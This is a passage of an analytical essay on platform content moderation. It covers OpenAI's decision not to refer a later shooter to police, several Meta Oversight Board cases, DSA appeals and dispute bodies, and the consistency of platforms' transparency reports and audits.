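Requiring imminence is harder to defend than setting a high bar. Van Rootselaar attacked eight months after OpenAI reviewed her account, so a reviewer who judged in June 2025 that nothing was imminent was literally correct. The requirement excludes people whose plans are months away, when police, doctors and family have the most time to intervene. Requiring a credible risk already protects novelists and people who are merely angry from being reported. Imminence matters for whether the police may break down a door, but they can respond to a less urgent report by checking their records or talking to the family.

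The police may also know things that the company doesn't. OpenAI had the conversations, and the police had the history of earlier contacts and apprehensions. Either might look inconclusive alone but alarming when combined with the other. If a company contacts the police only when its own evidence is conclusive, it won't find out what they could have added in other cases.

Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, objects to leaving the choice to companies. He told Bond that only those who profit from the technology examine the companies' safety systems, and he contrasts self-regulation with a requirement to report violent threats.

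US law already requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and OpenAI sent it 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026. The comparison with threats of violence is limited, because possessing such material is itself a crime, while judging a conversation about guns requires predicting what the user will do. However, these reports go to a clearinghouse before they reach the police. A similar body for threats of violence could combine reports from several companies and discard the weakest, so that police would visit fewer innocent people.

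### What nobody knows

Nobody can say whether a referral would have prevented the attack. Even British Columbia, in its lawsuit against OpenAI, claims only that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy", and the evidence supports no stronger claim. The earlier contacts with police might have made officers take a report more seriously. But those contacts hadn't prevented the attack, and the effect of a police visit in June 2025 would have had to last until February to prevent it.

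Outsiders also don't know how many similar accounts OpenAI banned without telling the police. The shooting drew attention to one of them. OpenAI could easily have referred all of them if there were ten, but among ten thousand, reviewers may have had no way to tell at the time that this one was different.

On 3 December 2026 Jacqueline Scott Corley, the federal judge in California who is hearing the cases, ordered that Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT be released on 8 December, except for those about weapons and explosives. Readers may then be able to judge whether it was reasonable to decide that she didn't meet the "credible and imminent" test, although they will know what happened afterwards, which the reviewers didn't.

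Internal documents, unlike the conversations, might show who made the decision and why. British Columbia's privacy commissioner has ordered OpenAI to produce some of them as part of an investigation. The company has asked the province's Supreme Court to review that order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

### A fake video that fell between rules

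Everyone agrees that the account in the Tumbler Ridge case broke OpenAI's policies, so the dispute is about evidence and action. In a case the Oversight Board decided in September 2026, the dispute was about whether Meta's rules covered the harm.

In November 2025 a Facebook user posted a short video in which a Labour Party councillor in Scotland appeared to say that refugees were welcome even if they raped local women. The video was realistic but apparently AI-generated, and the sound didn't quite match her face. The video and the photo album it belonged to received more than 5,000 views in total.

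The councillor and another person reported the video as bullying and harassment. Meta's systems didn't prioritise it for human review, and no person looked at it even after both people appealed. Meta examined it properly only when the Board raised the case, and concluded that it broke no rule and didn't need an AI label. The Board overruled Meta in *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*, but its members disagreed about nearly every rule that might apply.

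| Meta's policy | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful conduct | Remove, because the video accuses refugees as a group of serious crimes | Leave up, because it targets the councillor's supposed views and is political speech |
| Misinformation | Don't remove, but add a "High Risk AI" label | One minority wanted a milder label, another wanted removal |

The Board also found that the rule on bullying didn't require removal, because public figures get less protection under it than private individuals.

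The councillor complained that someone had attributed to her words she hadn't said, but the Board ordered the video's removal because of what the words implied about refugees. Under the majority's reasoning, a fake video in which she promised to close the local hospital would probably have stayed up with a label, even if it had made her lose the next election.

This case allows a cleaner use of the sensitivity test than the shooting does, because the missing step eventually took place. It would be natural to blame the review queue, since two reports and two appeals never reached a person. But Meta's staff did finally review the video, and they left it up. Faster routing to the same staff with the same reading of the rules would only have produced the wrong answer sooner. (A routine reviewer might have decided differently from the people who answered the Board, but the bullying rule that the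 two users had cited would not have supported removal.)

The Oversight Board wants Meta to use "High Risk" labels in more situations, reduce the spread of deceptive AI content, increase penalties for accounts that repeatedly share it, and publish more data on when it applies labels. Bell (2026) reports in *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes* that the Board called the current rules "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" and asked Meta to prioritize AI content that users report. Reviewing reported deepfakes sooner would help most if Meta also changed the rules.

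### Who writes the rules, and under what pressure

Companies write these rules themselves. According to Kwon, OpenAI's investigations team and legal department define the standards for referral, with advice from experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. At Meta, policy staff write the rules. The Oversight Board can overrule a decision on a single post but can only recommend a change to the rule behind it.

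Governments can press for changes without passing a law. After the shooting, Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's safety team and warned of regulation. O'Leary's letter followed two days after the meeting, with promises to keep strengthening the referral criteria and to set up a direct line to Canadian police. British Columbia has since asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code so that someone is accountable for what AI does, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

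Most of this pressure favours more referrals to the police. A family can sue over a shooting that a company might have prevented, and newspapers will report it. People who get an unnecessary police visit are scattered, may never learn why the officers came, and have no premier speaking for them. Before the shooting, the incentives probably favoured fewer referrals, because a company that reports its users to the police risks losing them. A standard written under either pressure may not be the one that does the least harm.

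By November 2026 OpenAI faced 41 lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, and it has asked the court to dismiss them all. It argues that the First Amendment protects conversations with a chatbot, as it does books and video games, and that it had no duty to warn the police, according to *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026). Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten. He argues that ChatGPT played a role similar to a psychotherapist's for some users. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

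If the plaintiffs win, a duty that begins only when an employee has read an alarming conversation would give companies a reason to have employees read fewer of them. Legislators could avoid this by also requiring companies to look for planned violence, but companies would then scrutinize far more private conversations, nearly all of them harmless.

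## User reports, escalation and appeals

Users can appeal if the platform wrongly removes their post, or report a threat that it missed. The platform may then restore the post or take down the threat. It may also correct whatever caused the mistake, such as a badly chosen threshold, an unclear rule or a reviewer's misunderstanding.

Reports and appeals usually correct mistakes late. News posts on Facebook got most of their engagement within little more than a day, so after three weeks, a similar post that was wrongly removed has lost most of its audience, and a hateful one that was left up has already reached most of its readers. Restoring an account helps more, because the owner regains old contacts and can post again. Fixing the cause of a mistake also protects people who never complain, so reports and appeals can prevent much more harm by exposing these causes than by correcting individual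 cases.

### Who has to complain

A platform knows whose posts it has removed, so it can notify those users. Turner (2026) writes in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* that Meta now notifies nearly all users whose content it restricts under local law. The target of an abusive post that the pipeline missed gets no notice. They have to find the post, which may be in a group they can't see, then report it, and appeal if the platform rejects the report. The DSA lets people in the EU challenge decisions to leave content up, but only if they have found the content.

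Meta treats some posts as bullying only if the target reports them. This makes sense because friends insult each other as a joke and an outsider may not be able to tell. But it means people under attack have to keep reading the attacks. The Oversight Board asked Meta to let users choose someone to report on their behalf. Meta replied that this would be technically difficult and open to abuse, and at the end of 2025 it was still considering the idea.

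Even when the target of a post reports it, the report may not help them. When several people report the same post, Meta's system picks one report to represent them all, and if it picks a stranger's, the reviewer may not learn that the target complained. Meta is looking into ways to fix this.

Some targets don't know there is anything to report. In a case about an AI-generated intimate video, Meta told the Oversight Board that it had no indication the woman was real, because she hadn't reported the video. The Board answered that AI-generated impersonation is non-consensual by default.

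Platforms may also close a report without reviewing it. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) describes a report about an explicit AI-generated image on Instagram. Meta's system closed the report after 48 hours because nobody had reviewed it, and then automatically closed the appeal. Meta removed the image only after the Oversight Board took the case.

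Ordinary reports sometimes work. In February 2026, two users reported an Instagram account that had a racial slur in its name and a profile picture showing leaders of the Iron Guard, a Romanian fascist movement. A reviewer examined the picture, and Meta disabled the account, according to the Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026). The account had posted nothing else, so software that scores posts would have had little content to score.

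The DSA requires platforms to prioritise reports from organisations with "trusted flagger" status. One of them, the French association Point de Contact, classified 45,086 items as illegal in 2025. According to INHOPE's *Point de Contact Publishes 2025 Transparency Report* (2026), the overall removal rate was 97%, but it was only 64% for intimate images shared without consent.

User reports now matter more at Meta because of what it calls a "company-wide shift away from automated detection in favor of user reports". This should reduce wrongful removals, but it leaves more detection to users. In the earlier four-factor example, classifiers found 37.5% of violating posts and user reports found 20%, so half of the posts reached review. If the platform halved its automated detection, only 35% would reach review, and the share of harmful exposure prevented would fall from 21.6% to 15.1%. To make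 up the difference, users would have to report about 38% of violating posts, up from 20%.

Reports also come later than automated detection, since someone has to see the post first. In a group whose members all enjoy the abuse, there may be no reports at all. More reports help only if the platform acts on them. Meta's staff estimated that the company mostly failed to act on reports of scam messages in 2023.

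### The journalist who knew people at Meta

In June 2026 the Oversight Board decided its first case about a banned account, which was on Instagram and had more than 70,000 followers. Its owner had posted two images of a female journalist with a bullseye over her face. In a third post he called her a "whore" and accused her, without evidence, of sexual activity with a public figure.

The journalist told the Board that he had a history of violence, stalked her offline and harassed her through several accounts. His posts led to a barrage of threats from others, and she had to take security measures that restricted her work and private life.

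According to the Oversight Board's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures*, Meta reviewed these posts together only after she complained to employees she knew, who escalated her complaints to internal teams twice. The first time, Meta removed the post with the sexual insult and gave the account a strike. It identified the bullseye images as threats only the second time, and then permanently disabled the account and others linked to the same man. By then she had gone to the police herself.

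Meta had already restricted this account ten times, seven of them for 30 days each. It had also quickly removed two other posts, one with an anti-gay slur and one with a photo of an apparent sex act. But the restrictions only stopped the account's owner from broadcasting live. Instagram doesn't temporarily suspend accounts that break its rules, so he could keep posting pictures.

Meta's written rules already covered visual threats, and a single severe threat was enough for a ban. But Meta failed to get the images to someone who would recognise what they meant. A faster route to specialists might not have been enough, because Meta's first escalated review either missed the threats or didn't look at them. The Board suggested that more specific guidance for reviewers might have helped.

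The Board agreed with the ban but was seriously concerned about the delay. It wrote that a user without the journalist's connections "would be faced with no recourse". Her contacts got Meta to correct its decision, but that alone didn't help future targets, who may have no contacts at the company.

The Board received more than 750 eligible public comments on the case, and most were about the opposite problem. Users wrote that Meta had banned them without a reason they could understand, or for one they thought was wrong. Many said Meta had falsely accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material. Others said they had lost their accounts after strangers broke into them.

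Some commenters couldn't appeal, and others said Meta rejected their appeals within moments. One commenter in the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal* wrote that appeals are "often auto-denied with no meaningful review". Some people opened new accounts just to pay for Meta Verified, a subscription that includes access to support staff, but got no useful help. Meta then disabled some of the new accounts because banned users aren't allowed to open them.

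People with a grievance are the most likely to comment, so the comments can't show how common wrongful bans are, and some commenters may have deserved their bans. But the speed of the rejections matters even if most of the bans were right. Under the Board's guidance, an appeal isn't effective if it runs the same decision through the same automated process. This is the extreme case of correlated checks, where the second check repeats every mistake the first one made.

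Meta also has a formal programme, cross-check, to protect important accounts from wrongful removal. A person reviews a decision against a listed account before Meta acts on it. In October 2026 the Oversight Board (2026) criticised Meta for wrongly removing the Instagram account of "No Kings", a protest movement against President Trump, ahead of the US midterm elections. The Board said that Meta's systems for preventing mistakes should have caught the error, and that it was unclear why the movement's accounts weren't on the list.

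According to *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (Combs, 2026), Meta blamed technical glitches for the removals. The Board also said that specialists should have reviewed the fraud restrictions that Meta wrongly placed on the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who was running for re-election. A list of accounts for specialist review protects only those that someone thought to add, and people are much more likely to think of a president than a new protest movement.

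### 165 million appeals

Users in the EU appealed 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal systems in the DSA's first two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million (European Commission, *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions*, 2026). Without a right to appeal, users would probably have got far fewer decisions reversed.

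It would be a mistake to conclude that 30% of all moderation decisions are wrong, because people choose which decisions to appeal. Let *a* be the share of removals that users appeal, *r* the share of appeals that succeed, and *u* the share of unappealed removals that are wrong. If the platform decides every appeal correctly, the error rate across all removals is

$$e = a\,r + (1-a)\,u$$

Suppose a platform removes 1,000,000 posts, users appeal 5% of the removals, and the platform reverses 30% of those it reviews on appeal. It has then admitted 15,000 mistakes, or 1.5% of all removals. The true error rate depends almost entirely on the 950,000 removals that nobody appealed.

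| Share of unappealed removals that are wrong | Error rate for all removals |
|---|---|
| None | 1.5% |
| 3% | 4.4% |
| 15% | 15.8% |
| 30%, the same as for appealed removals | 30% |
| All | 96.5% |

The last row is an absurd estimate, but the appeal figures alone don't rule it out. People with a good case have more reason to appeal, which suggests the true rate is below 30%. But many people with a good case don't appeal, because they don't know they can, don't have time or expect an automatic rejection. Other people don't appeal because they know they broke the rules, which may be why the owner of the Iron Guard account never did.

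A random sample of removals would show what share were wrong. If it were 9%, which is roughly what Meta's own figures imply for Facebook, the platform would have made 90,000 mistakes and appeals would have fixed 15,000 of them, leaving five unfixed for each one fixed.

A reversal rate is a poor way to compare platforms. Two platforms that made the same removals could have reversal rates of 0% and 100% if one rejected every appeal and the other granted every appeal. A falling rate could mean that the original decisions have improved or that the people deciding appeals have become stricter.

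### Appeals Centre Europe

Users in the EU can also take a dispute to an independent body certified under the DSA. In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platforms' decisions in 52% of the cases they closed.

Appeals Centre Europe checks whether platforms' decisions were consistent with their own rules. Submitting a dispute is free, and the platform doesn't have to follow the result. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026. About 12,400 were eligible, and it had decided more than 10,200 of them by the end of the period.

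| Decision | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Overturned after seeing the content | 1,714 | 17% |
| Upheld after seeing the content | 1,193 | 12% |
| Decided for the user because the platform supplied no content | 7,378 | 72% |

The Centre overturned 59% of the decisions it could review. The overall overturn rate would be 17% if the platforms were right in every case where they supplied nothing, and 88% if they were wrong in all of them.

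The missing content mostly concerns banned accounts. The Centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions but could review fewer than 150, and it overturned the suspension in 35% of those. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible cases. Platforms sometimes said they couldn't find the content, or sent only the text of the user's profile. The 35% could be too low if platforms mainly sent the cases they expected to win, or too high if the cases they withheld included a lot of obvious spam.

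A default decision formally favours the user, but nobody has examined whether the ban was right, and the platform can ignore the decision. Every week the Centre gets messages from users who feel let down by the process.

The Centre can more easily review disputes about content that platforms left up, because the user can often provide a link if the platform doesn't respond. It reviewed more than 2,100 of these disputes and overturned the platforms' decisions in 63% of them. For content that users had reported as hate speech, it overturned 70%.

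| Platform | Decisions to leave up reported hate speech, reviewed | Overturned | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 291 | 242 | 83% |
| Instagram | 565 | 418 | 74% |
| Facebook | 385 | 235 | 61% |
| YouTube | 192 | 111 | 58% |
| Total | 1,433 | 1,006 | 70% |

These percentages don't show how often platforms wrongly reject reports of hate speech. Campaign groups brought many of the disputes, and they may have picked clear violations. They may also have picked different kinds of cases on different platforms, so the table isn't a reliable ranking of the platforms.

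The largest groups seem to have only a limited effect on the overturn rate, though. Three organisations from Slovakia, Poland and Belgium account for more than 1,000 of the reviewed disputes about content left up, and 68% of those decisions were overturned. Without them, the overturn rate for all disputes of this kind would fall from 63% to roughly 57%. The remaining users also chose which cases to dispute, but an independent reviewer found that the platform had left up at least 1,006 pieces of reported hate speech that broke its rules.

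Platforms could also use the disputes to correct their systems. The Slovak group, digiQ, won 84% of its reviewed cases. Most of them involved hate speech in Slovak that had got past automated filters or that the platform had never assessed. Repeated failures in one language suggest a weak classifier, too few Slovak-speaking reviewers, or both.

Platforms often don't even correct the individual decision. The Centre sent them more than 1,000 decisions on the three groups' cases and knows of only a handful that they carried out. In another set of disputes, over racist comments on Instagram during and after a football match between Liverpool and Galatasaray, it overturned Meta's decision in all 20 cases it had reviewed, but several of the comments stayed up. The outcome can be better when a user wants a post restored. Meta restored a Czech photographer's artistic nude in March 2026, about three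 months after the dispute began.

The Centre takes 65 days on average to reach a decision, so it can do little to limit how many people see a hateful post, even if the platform complies immediately. Its decisions would prevent more harm if platforms used them to identify what their pipelines repeatedly miss.

### One cartoon and 215 appeals

In an older case, Meta reversed hundreds of decisions without correcting the mistake behind them. In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon based on the crest of the national police. It showed three officers beating a person on the ground. Meta removed the post 16 months later, in January 2022.

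A reviewer had mistakenly added the cartoon to a bank of images linked to criminal organisations. Two reviewers are supposed to agree before an image enters this kind of bank, so either both misjudged the cartoon or the safeguard failed. Meta uses such banks for hash matching, in some cases on old posts as well as new uploads. Once the cartoon was in the bank, software automatically removed copies of it from Facebook.

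When the user appealed, Meta dropped its original reason but upheld the removal, deciding that the cartoon broke its rule against inciting violence. It later admitted that both decisions were wrong. According to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), users appealed 215 removals of the image, and 210 of the appeals (98%) succeeded. Even so, the cartoon stayed in the bank until the Board took up the case.

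Meta had software to detect this kind of problem, and the number of removals and successful appeals triggered an alert to an engineering team around the time Meta removed the user's post. A month later, nobody had reviewed the entry. The Board couldn't establish whether the engineers had told the people who could judge the image.

A feedback path lets the results of individual reviews change the part of the pipeline that made the mistake. It exists only if someone or something detects the pattern and tells a person with the authority to change that part, and that person acts. In the cartoon case, the software detected the pattern, but no one removed the entry in response to the alert.

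If successful appeals don't lead the platform to correct the entry that caused the removals, wrongful removals accumulate. Suppose a wrong entry removes 100 posts a day, 5% of the affected users appeal, and 98% of the appeals succeed. After 30 days, the platform has removed 3,000 posts and restored 147. If it instead suspends the entry after ten successful appeals, with the appeals process no more accurate than before, the removals stop after about two days and 200 posts, and the platform can then restore all the posts at once.

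The case is also an exception to the warning about reversal rates. The unappealed removals were as wrong as the appealed ones, because they all involved the same harmless image, and Meta eventually reversed every one. Outsiders still can't calculate what share of users appealed, because Meta didn't allow the Board to publish the total number of removals.

A bank also applies correct decisions to copies of the same content. After the Board took the case about the explicit AI image, Meta added that image to a bank so that its software could find and remove copies. One well-founded report can protect the person shown from many later uploads, without her having to find each one.

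### What has changed since 2022

The Board asked Meta to recheck banked images that lead to many successful appeals, set a time limit for removing wrong entries, and publish error rates for the banks. Meta partly accepted the first request, but said it would have to proceed gradually because no single team runs all the banks. It also agreed to work towards time limits, which will probably vary because the banks serve different policies and purposes.

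In *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in June 2023, Meta explains that its Global Operations teams now receive alerts about unusual numbers of appeals. These teams can remove a wrong entry and add the image to an "ignore" bank, which stops the software from removing the image again. For some established banks, staff pull out entries with a high rate of appeals within 48 hours so that someone can recheck them.

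Some teams also had an "appeals circuit breaker", and Meta expected more to adopt it. Once a small number of appeals over an image have succeeded, and they make up a large enough share of all its appeals, the circuit breaker pauses enforcement against the image until someone has reviewed it again. This should work well for a case like the cartoon, where nearly every appeal succeeded.

Meta refused to publish error rates for the banks, arguing that they are only one part of a larger system and that a later step may correct an earlier error. This is a fair reason not to judge one part by itself. But in the cartoon case, the later step corrected 210 errors without removing their cause, so the public would need to know both how many appeals succeed and how long wrong entries stay in the banks.

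Meta still has a system that flags banks that may be causing wrongful removals. The Board has since asked for a similar system for symbols that Meta associates with dangerous organisations, because those symbols can also have innocent uses. At the end of 2025, Meta was still assessing that request. It was also considering whether to prioritise appeals for human review if the user invokes an exception to a rule or if the decision led to restrictions on their account.

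The circuit breaker depends on successful appeals, so it can't help when software rejects appeals automatically, as many banned users believe happened to them. It also corrects only wrongful removals. A similar mechanism for missed threats could start with reports that Meta first rejected or overlooked but later found to be correct. After the journalist's second escalation, for example, Meta could have searched Instagram for other pictures with a bullseye over someone's face.

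## What transparency reports and audits can show

The public knows how long Meta left the Colombian cartoon in its image bank because the Oversight Board investigated that case. To locate other failures, outsiders need evidence about each part of the pipeline, including the four factors in the earlier model. Platforms publish little of this evidence in the EU.

| Factor | What would measure it | What platforms publish |
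|---|---|---|
| Rule coverage | A sample of harmful posts, including those the rules allow | Nothing direct |
| Share reaching review | A sample of posts that nobody flagged | Counts of reports and removals |
| Reviewer detection rate | Independent rechecks of reviewers' decisions | Appeals and their outcomes |
| Exposure still to come | Views before and after removal | Dates of posting and decision, without views |

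### The common template

The DSA requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to report on their moderation twice a year. Platforms used to choose their own formats, but in February 2026 they published the first reports using a common machine-readable template, covering July to December 2025. According to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026), anyone can now easily compare how many decisions platforms make about scams or the protection of minors.

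Platforms report the notices they receive about illegal content, including those from trusted flaggers, and the actions they take in response. They also report the actions they take on their own initiative, the outcomes of appeals, and the number of reviewers for each language. They have to give indicators of the accuracy of automated moderation in each of the EU's 24 official languages. They don't have to publish their thresholds or how many people saw violating content.

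*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) checked the first reports from eight social media platforms. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave accuracy by country instead of by language, and Pinterest gave neither. X gave it for seven languages. A weak classifier for Slovak could therefore go unnoticed on most of these platforms.

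The staffing figures have gaps too. YouTube listed 6,024 reviewers without assigning them to any language, and X listed slightly more reviewers who know English than reviewers in total. *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission* points out that the DSA doesn't set a minimum number of reviewers, so these counts are the main public check on whether a platform has any who can read a given language.

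Platforms also send the Commission a record of each decision to restrict content. *Trading nuance for scale?* (2025) describes how these statements of reasons, the same explanations that users receive, go automatically into a public database. A record omits the content itself but gives its type, the date of posting, the kind of violation, and whether software detected the item or decided the case.

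The source labels in moderation records can be misleading. In May 2026 a platform acted on a text post and gave the source as "Own voluntary initiative" in the European Commission's *Statement of reason details*, but wrote in the free-text explanation that it had detected the violation "based on a report". A count of records by source would wrongly attribute this detection to the platform's own searches.

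Totals are hard to interpret even when the labels are right. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed*, from the Danish Ministry of Higher Education and Science, cites research by Digitalt Ansvar, which found that Meta cut moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74% during 2025. A cut like that could leave more violating posts up, prevent wrongful removals, or do both.

### What TikTok calls accuracy

TikTok removed about 112 million pieces of content in the EU in the second half of 2025, up from the 27.8 million reported for the first half in its *Digital Services Act* (2025). The new total includes comments for the first time, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, so the fourfold rise isn't evidence of more violations or better detection.

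According to Social Media Today, TikTok also reported that software handled 93.8% of all violating content without human review, and that 97.6% of those automated decisions were "confirmed as correct". The outlet puts TikTok's removals for the first half of 2026 at about 104 million, 94.1% of them automated.

TikTok also entered the figures of 97.6% and 93.8% in the template as its precision and recall. The first is a reasonable measure of precision if the people who confirmed the decisions were right. The second appears to be the share of TikTok's removals that software made. If so, it isn't recall in the usual sense, because a violating video that nobody found doesn't count as a miss.

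A platform can report high precision while missing most violations. Suppose 100,000 posts violate the rules, and a platform removes 10,000 posts at 95% precision. It has caught 9,500 violations and missed 90,500, or 90.5%, but it could truthfully report that 95% of its removals were correct. If software made 9,380 of those removals, the platform could also report a "recall" of 93.8% under TikTok's apparent definition.

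TikTok has changed its definition of accuracy before. TikTok's *DSA Transparency report* (2023) for September of that year defined accuracy as the share of appealed videos and ads that the company did not reinstate, which was about 94%. The *DSA Transparency report* for the next three months defined it as the share of decisions that were upheld or maintained, and the figure rose to 98.6%. If the new definition counts removals that nobody appealed as correct, and users appealed about 23% of removals, the whole rise could have happened without any improvement in the software.

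TikTok's accuracy had reached 99.2% by the first half of 2025. It was 91.8% under the new template. The two figures probably measure different things, so the lower one may not mean that accuracy fell.

### Checking the numbers against each other

Anyone can test what a platform measured, because accuracy, precision and recall constrain one another. Let *a* be accuracy, *k* precision, *r* recall, and *p* the share of items in the calculation that violate a rule. The missed violations make up (1 − *r*)*p* of all items, and the wrongful actions make up *rp*(1 − *k*)/*k*. Together these are all the errors, which must equal 1 − *a*. Therefore

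$$p = \frac{1-a}{(1-r) + r\,(1-k)/k}$$

The first three columns of figures below come from the platforms' reports, as compiled by Trujillo and colleagues. The last column applies the formula.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of items that violate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% (rounded) | 96% | 52% | Under 1% |
| Instagram | 100% (rounded) | 97% | 73% | Under 2% |
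| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1.1% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | About 7% |
| YouTube, ads | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | 59% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | About 74% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible |

The platforms evidently didn't measure the same thing. Violating posts are rare on all large platforms, so a share of 75% or 96% can't describe everything users upload. TikTok removes only about 0.5% of uploads worldwide, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. If TikTok used the standard definition of accuracy, only about 14 of every 1,000 items in its calculation were harmless items that the software correctly left alone. This is consistent with TikTok having looked mainly at content it had removed.

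Snapchat's figures can't all describe the same set of decisions. If software catches 95 of 100 violating items at 94% precision, it misses five and wrongly removes about six harmless ones. Its accuracy is at least 89.6%, even if the set contains no other harmless items. Snap, which owns Snapchat, may have averaged results from several countries or used different samples for different measures.

Measured recall falls as a platform counts more of the violations it missed, so Facebook's recall of 52% may be lower than TikTok's because Meta counted more of them. The table therefore doesn't show that TikTok detects violations better than Facebook.

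YouTube's recall is the strangest figure because the software would catch only 16 of the about 10,800 violations in a million items. A system that never acted would have practically the same accuracy. Perhaps YouTube counts a video as missed if software flags it but a person makes the decision. Software did flag 99.5% of the 843 million comments removed from YouTube in one quarter of 2023, although YouTube later revised these figures because of reporting bugs, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*.

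### Two records of the same decisions

The reports and the database should describe the same activity. To check this, Trujillo and colleagues collected all 630 million statements of reasons that the eight platforms submitted for the second half of 2025. They compared the reports with the totals, the number of notices, the use of automation and the delay before each record reached the database.

The table shows actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their own terms.

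| Platform | Actions in the report | Actions in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 171.8 million | 183.9 million |
| Pinterest | 184.3 million | 168.6 million |
| TikTok | 258.7 million | 169.2 million |
| YouTube, user content | 30.0 million | 0.17 million |
| X | 20.9 million | None |
| Snapchat | 19.8 million | 0.69 million |

Counts of actions based on notices were no more consistent. The database listed 1.76 million Snapchat actions based on ordinary notices, while Snapchat's report listed 2,961. The database listed one YouTube action based on a notice from a trusted flagger, while YouTube's report listed 84.

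A platform's transparency report and its database records can conflict on details even when their totals agree. Meta reported extensive automated moderation on Facebook and Instagram but marked none of its database records as fully automated. In its report, Pinterest attributed a very high share of its actions to software alone, but its database records mostly show detection by people and partly automated decisions. Someone using the database to find out whether software or reviewers had caused a mistake could therefore blame the wrong one.

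The researchers also scored each platform's reporting from 1 to 5. X received 4.67 for its report and 1 for its database records. Almost all of those records concerned synthetic media, which X reported handling without automation on the day it was posted. The researchers call this implausible and suggest that separate teams at X prepare the two sets of data.

The figures were tested for consistency, which is easier to test than accuracy. Facebook's two totals are close, but both could omit the same failures. Published figures can also change. Snap replaced its report with a second version after about five weeks, according to its *European Union DSA Transparency Report* (2026).

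### Looking for an election in the data

A platform's response to a crisis should leave some trace in its records. In *When Transparency Falls Short*, Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026) looked for such a trace around the European Parliament elections of June 2024, analysing 1.58 billion moderation decisions made by the same eight platforms from March to October.

The researchers compared trends in the number of decisions and in the time from posting to decision before the vote, between the vote and the election of the Commission's president in July, and afterwards. They also looked for sudden shifts and examined the eight most prominent spikes. Most platforms' activity rose slightly more steeply in the middle period, but they found no meaningful change they could connect to the elections.

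LinkedIn was the exception. On 11 September it removed an unusual number of comments for election-related misinformation, about 45 days after users had posted them. The researchers could identify the reason because LinkedIn had chosen a specific category for the removals. On 10 May TikTok suspended a large number of accounts, but its explanations were too general to show whether the suspensions were related to the elections.

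Platforms had claimed in their risk assessments that they took special measures for the elections, and Tessa and colleagues' result doesn't rule that out. Extra staff might improve the quality of decisions without increasing their number, and measures that stop people from posting misinformation leave no post to remove. There may also have been little election content that broke the rules.

The size of the database makes small changes hard to see. TikTok submitted about 2.6 million records a day. If it normally removed 10,000 election-related posts a day and doubled that number, its total would rise by only 0.4%, which ordinary daily variation could hide. Specific labels would make the change visible, but in late 2024 platforms put an average of 41% of decisions into a catch-all category for content outside the "scope of platform service", down from 43% a year earlier. TikTok, Facebook, Instagram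 and LinkedIn left every optional field empty.

Some records were plainly wrong. For a single day, TikTok submitted about 12,000 records showing that it had moderated content before the content was published. These made up about 0.1% of that day's records, but a researcher who filtered the data by delay might keep many of them.

### The yearly audits

Article 37 of the DSA also requires the largest platforms to undergo an independent audit every year at their own expense. The auditor's fee can't depend on the result, and a company can't use the same auditor for more than ten years in a row. Google again appointed the accounting firm EY for its second audit, according to Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025).

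Auditors examine whether a company meets its legal obligations. Google's *Independent Audit on YouTube* (2024) begins with the company's list of the obligations it believes it has met, followed by the accountants' opinion. Auditors may test a company's internal controls, check samples of its work directly, or both.

*Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), by KPMG, itself an audit firm, compares the results for 21 platforms and two search engines. Across all obligations, 79% of opinions were positive, 15% were positive with comments and 6% were negative. But 19 of the 23 services received a negative opinion overall, which is some evidence that auditors are willing to give negative opinions to the companies that pay them.

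Obligations on moderation received the most negative opinions.

| Obligation | Negative opinions, 2024 | Negative opinions, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people who report content what was decided and how to challenge it | 15% | 43% |
| Process reports properly | 36% | 14% |
| Tell users the outcome of an appeal | 15% | 24% |
| Give priority to trusted flaggers | 0% | 23% |
| Tell the authorities about suspected threats to life | 15% | 5% |

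The comments in these audits sometimes identify a particular part of the pipeline that a company could fix. For threats to life, auditors found keyword lists too short to detect some threats, manual sorting that slowed the response, and significant delays in escalation. However, the audit opinions don't show how many threats the keyword lists missed or how many people the delays affected, so they can't show which fix would prevent the most harm.

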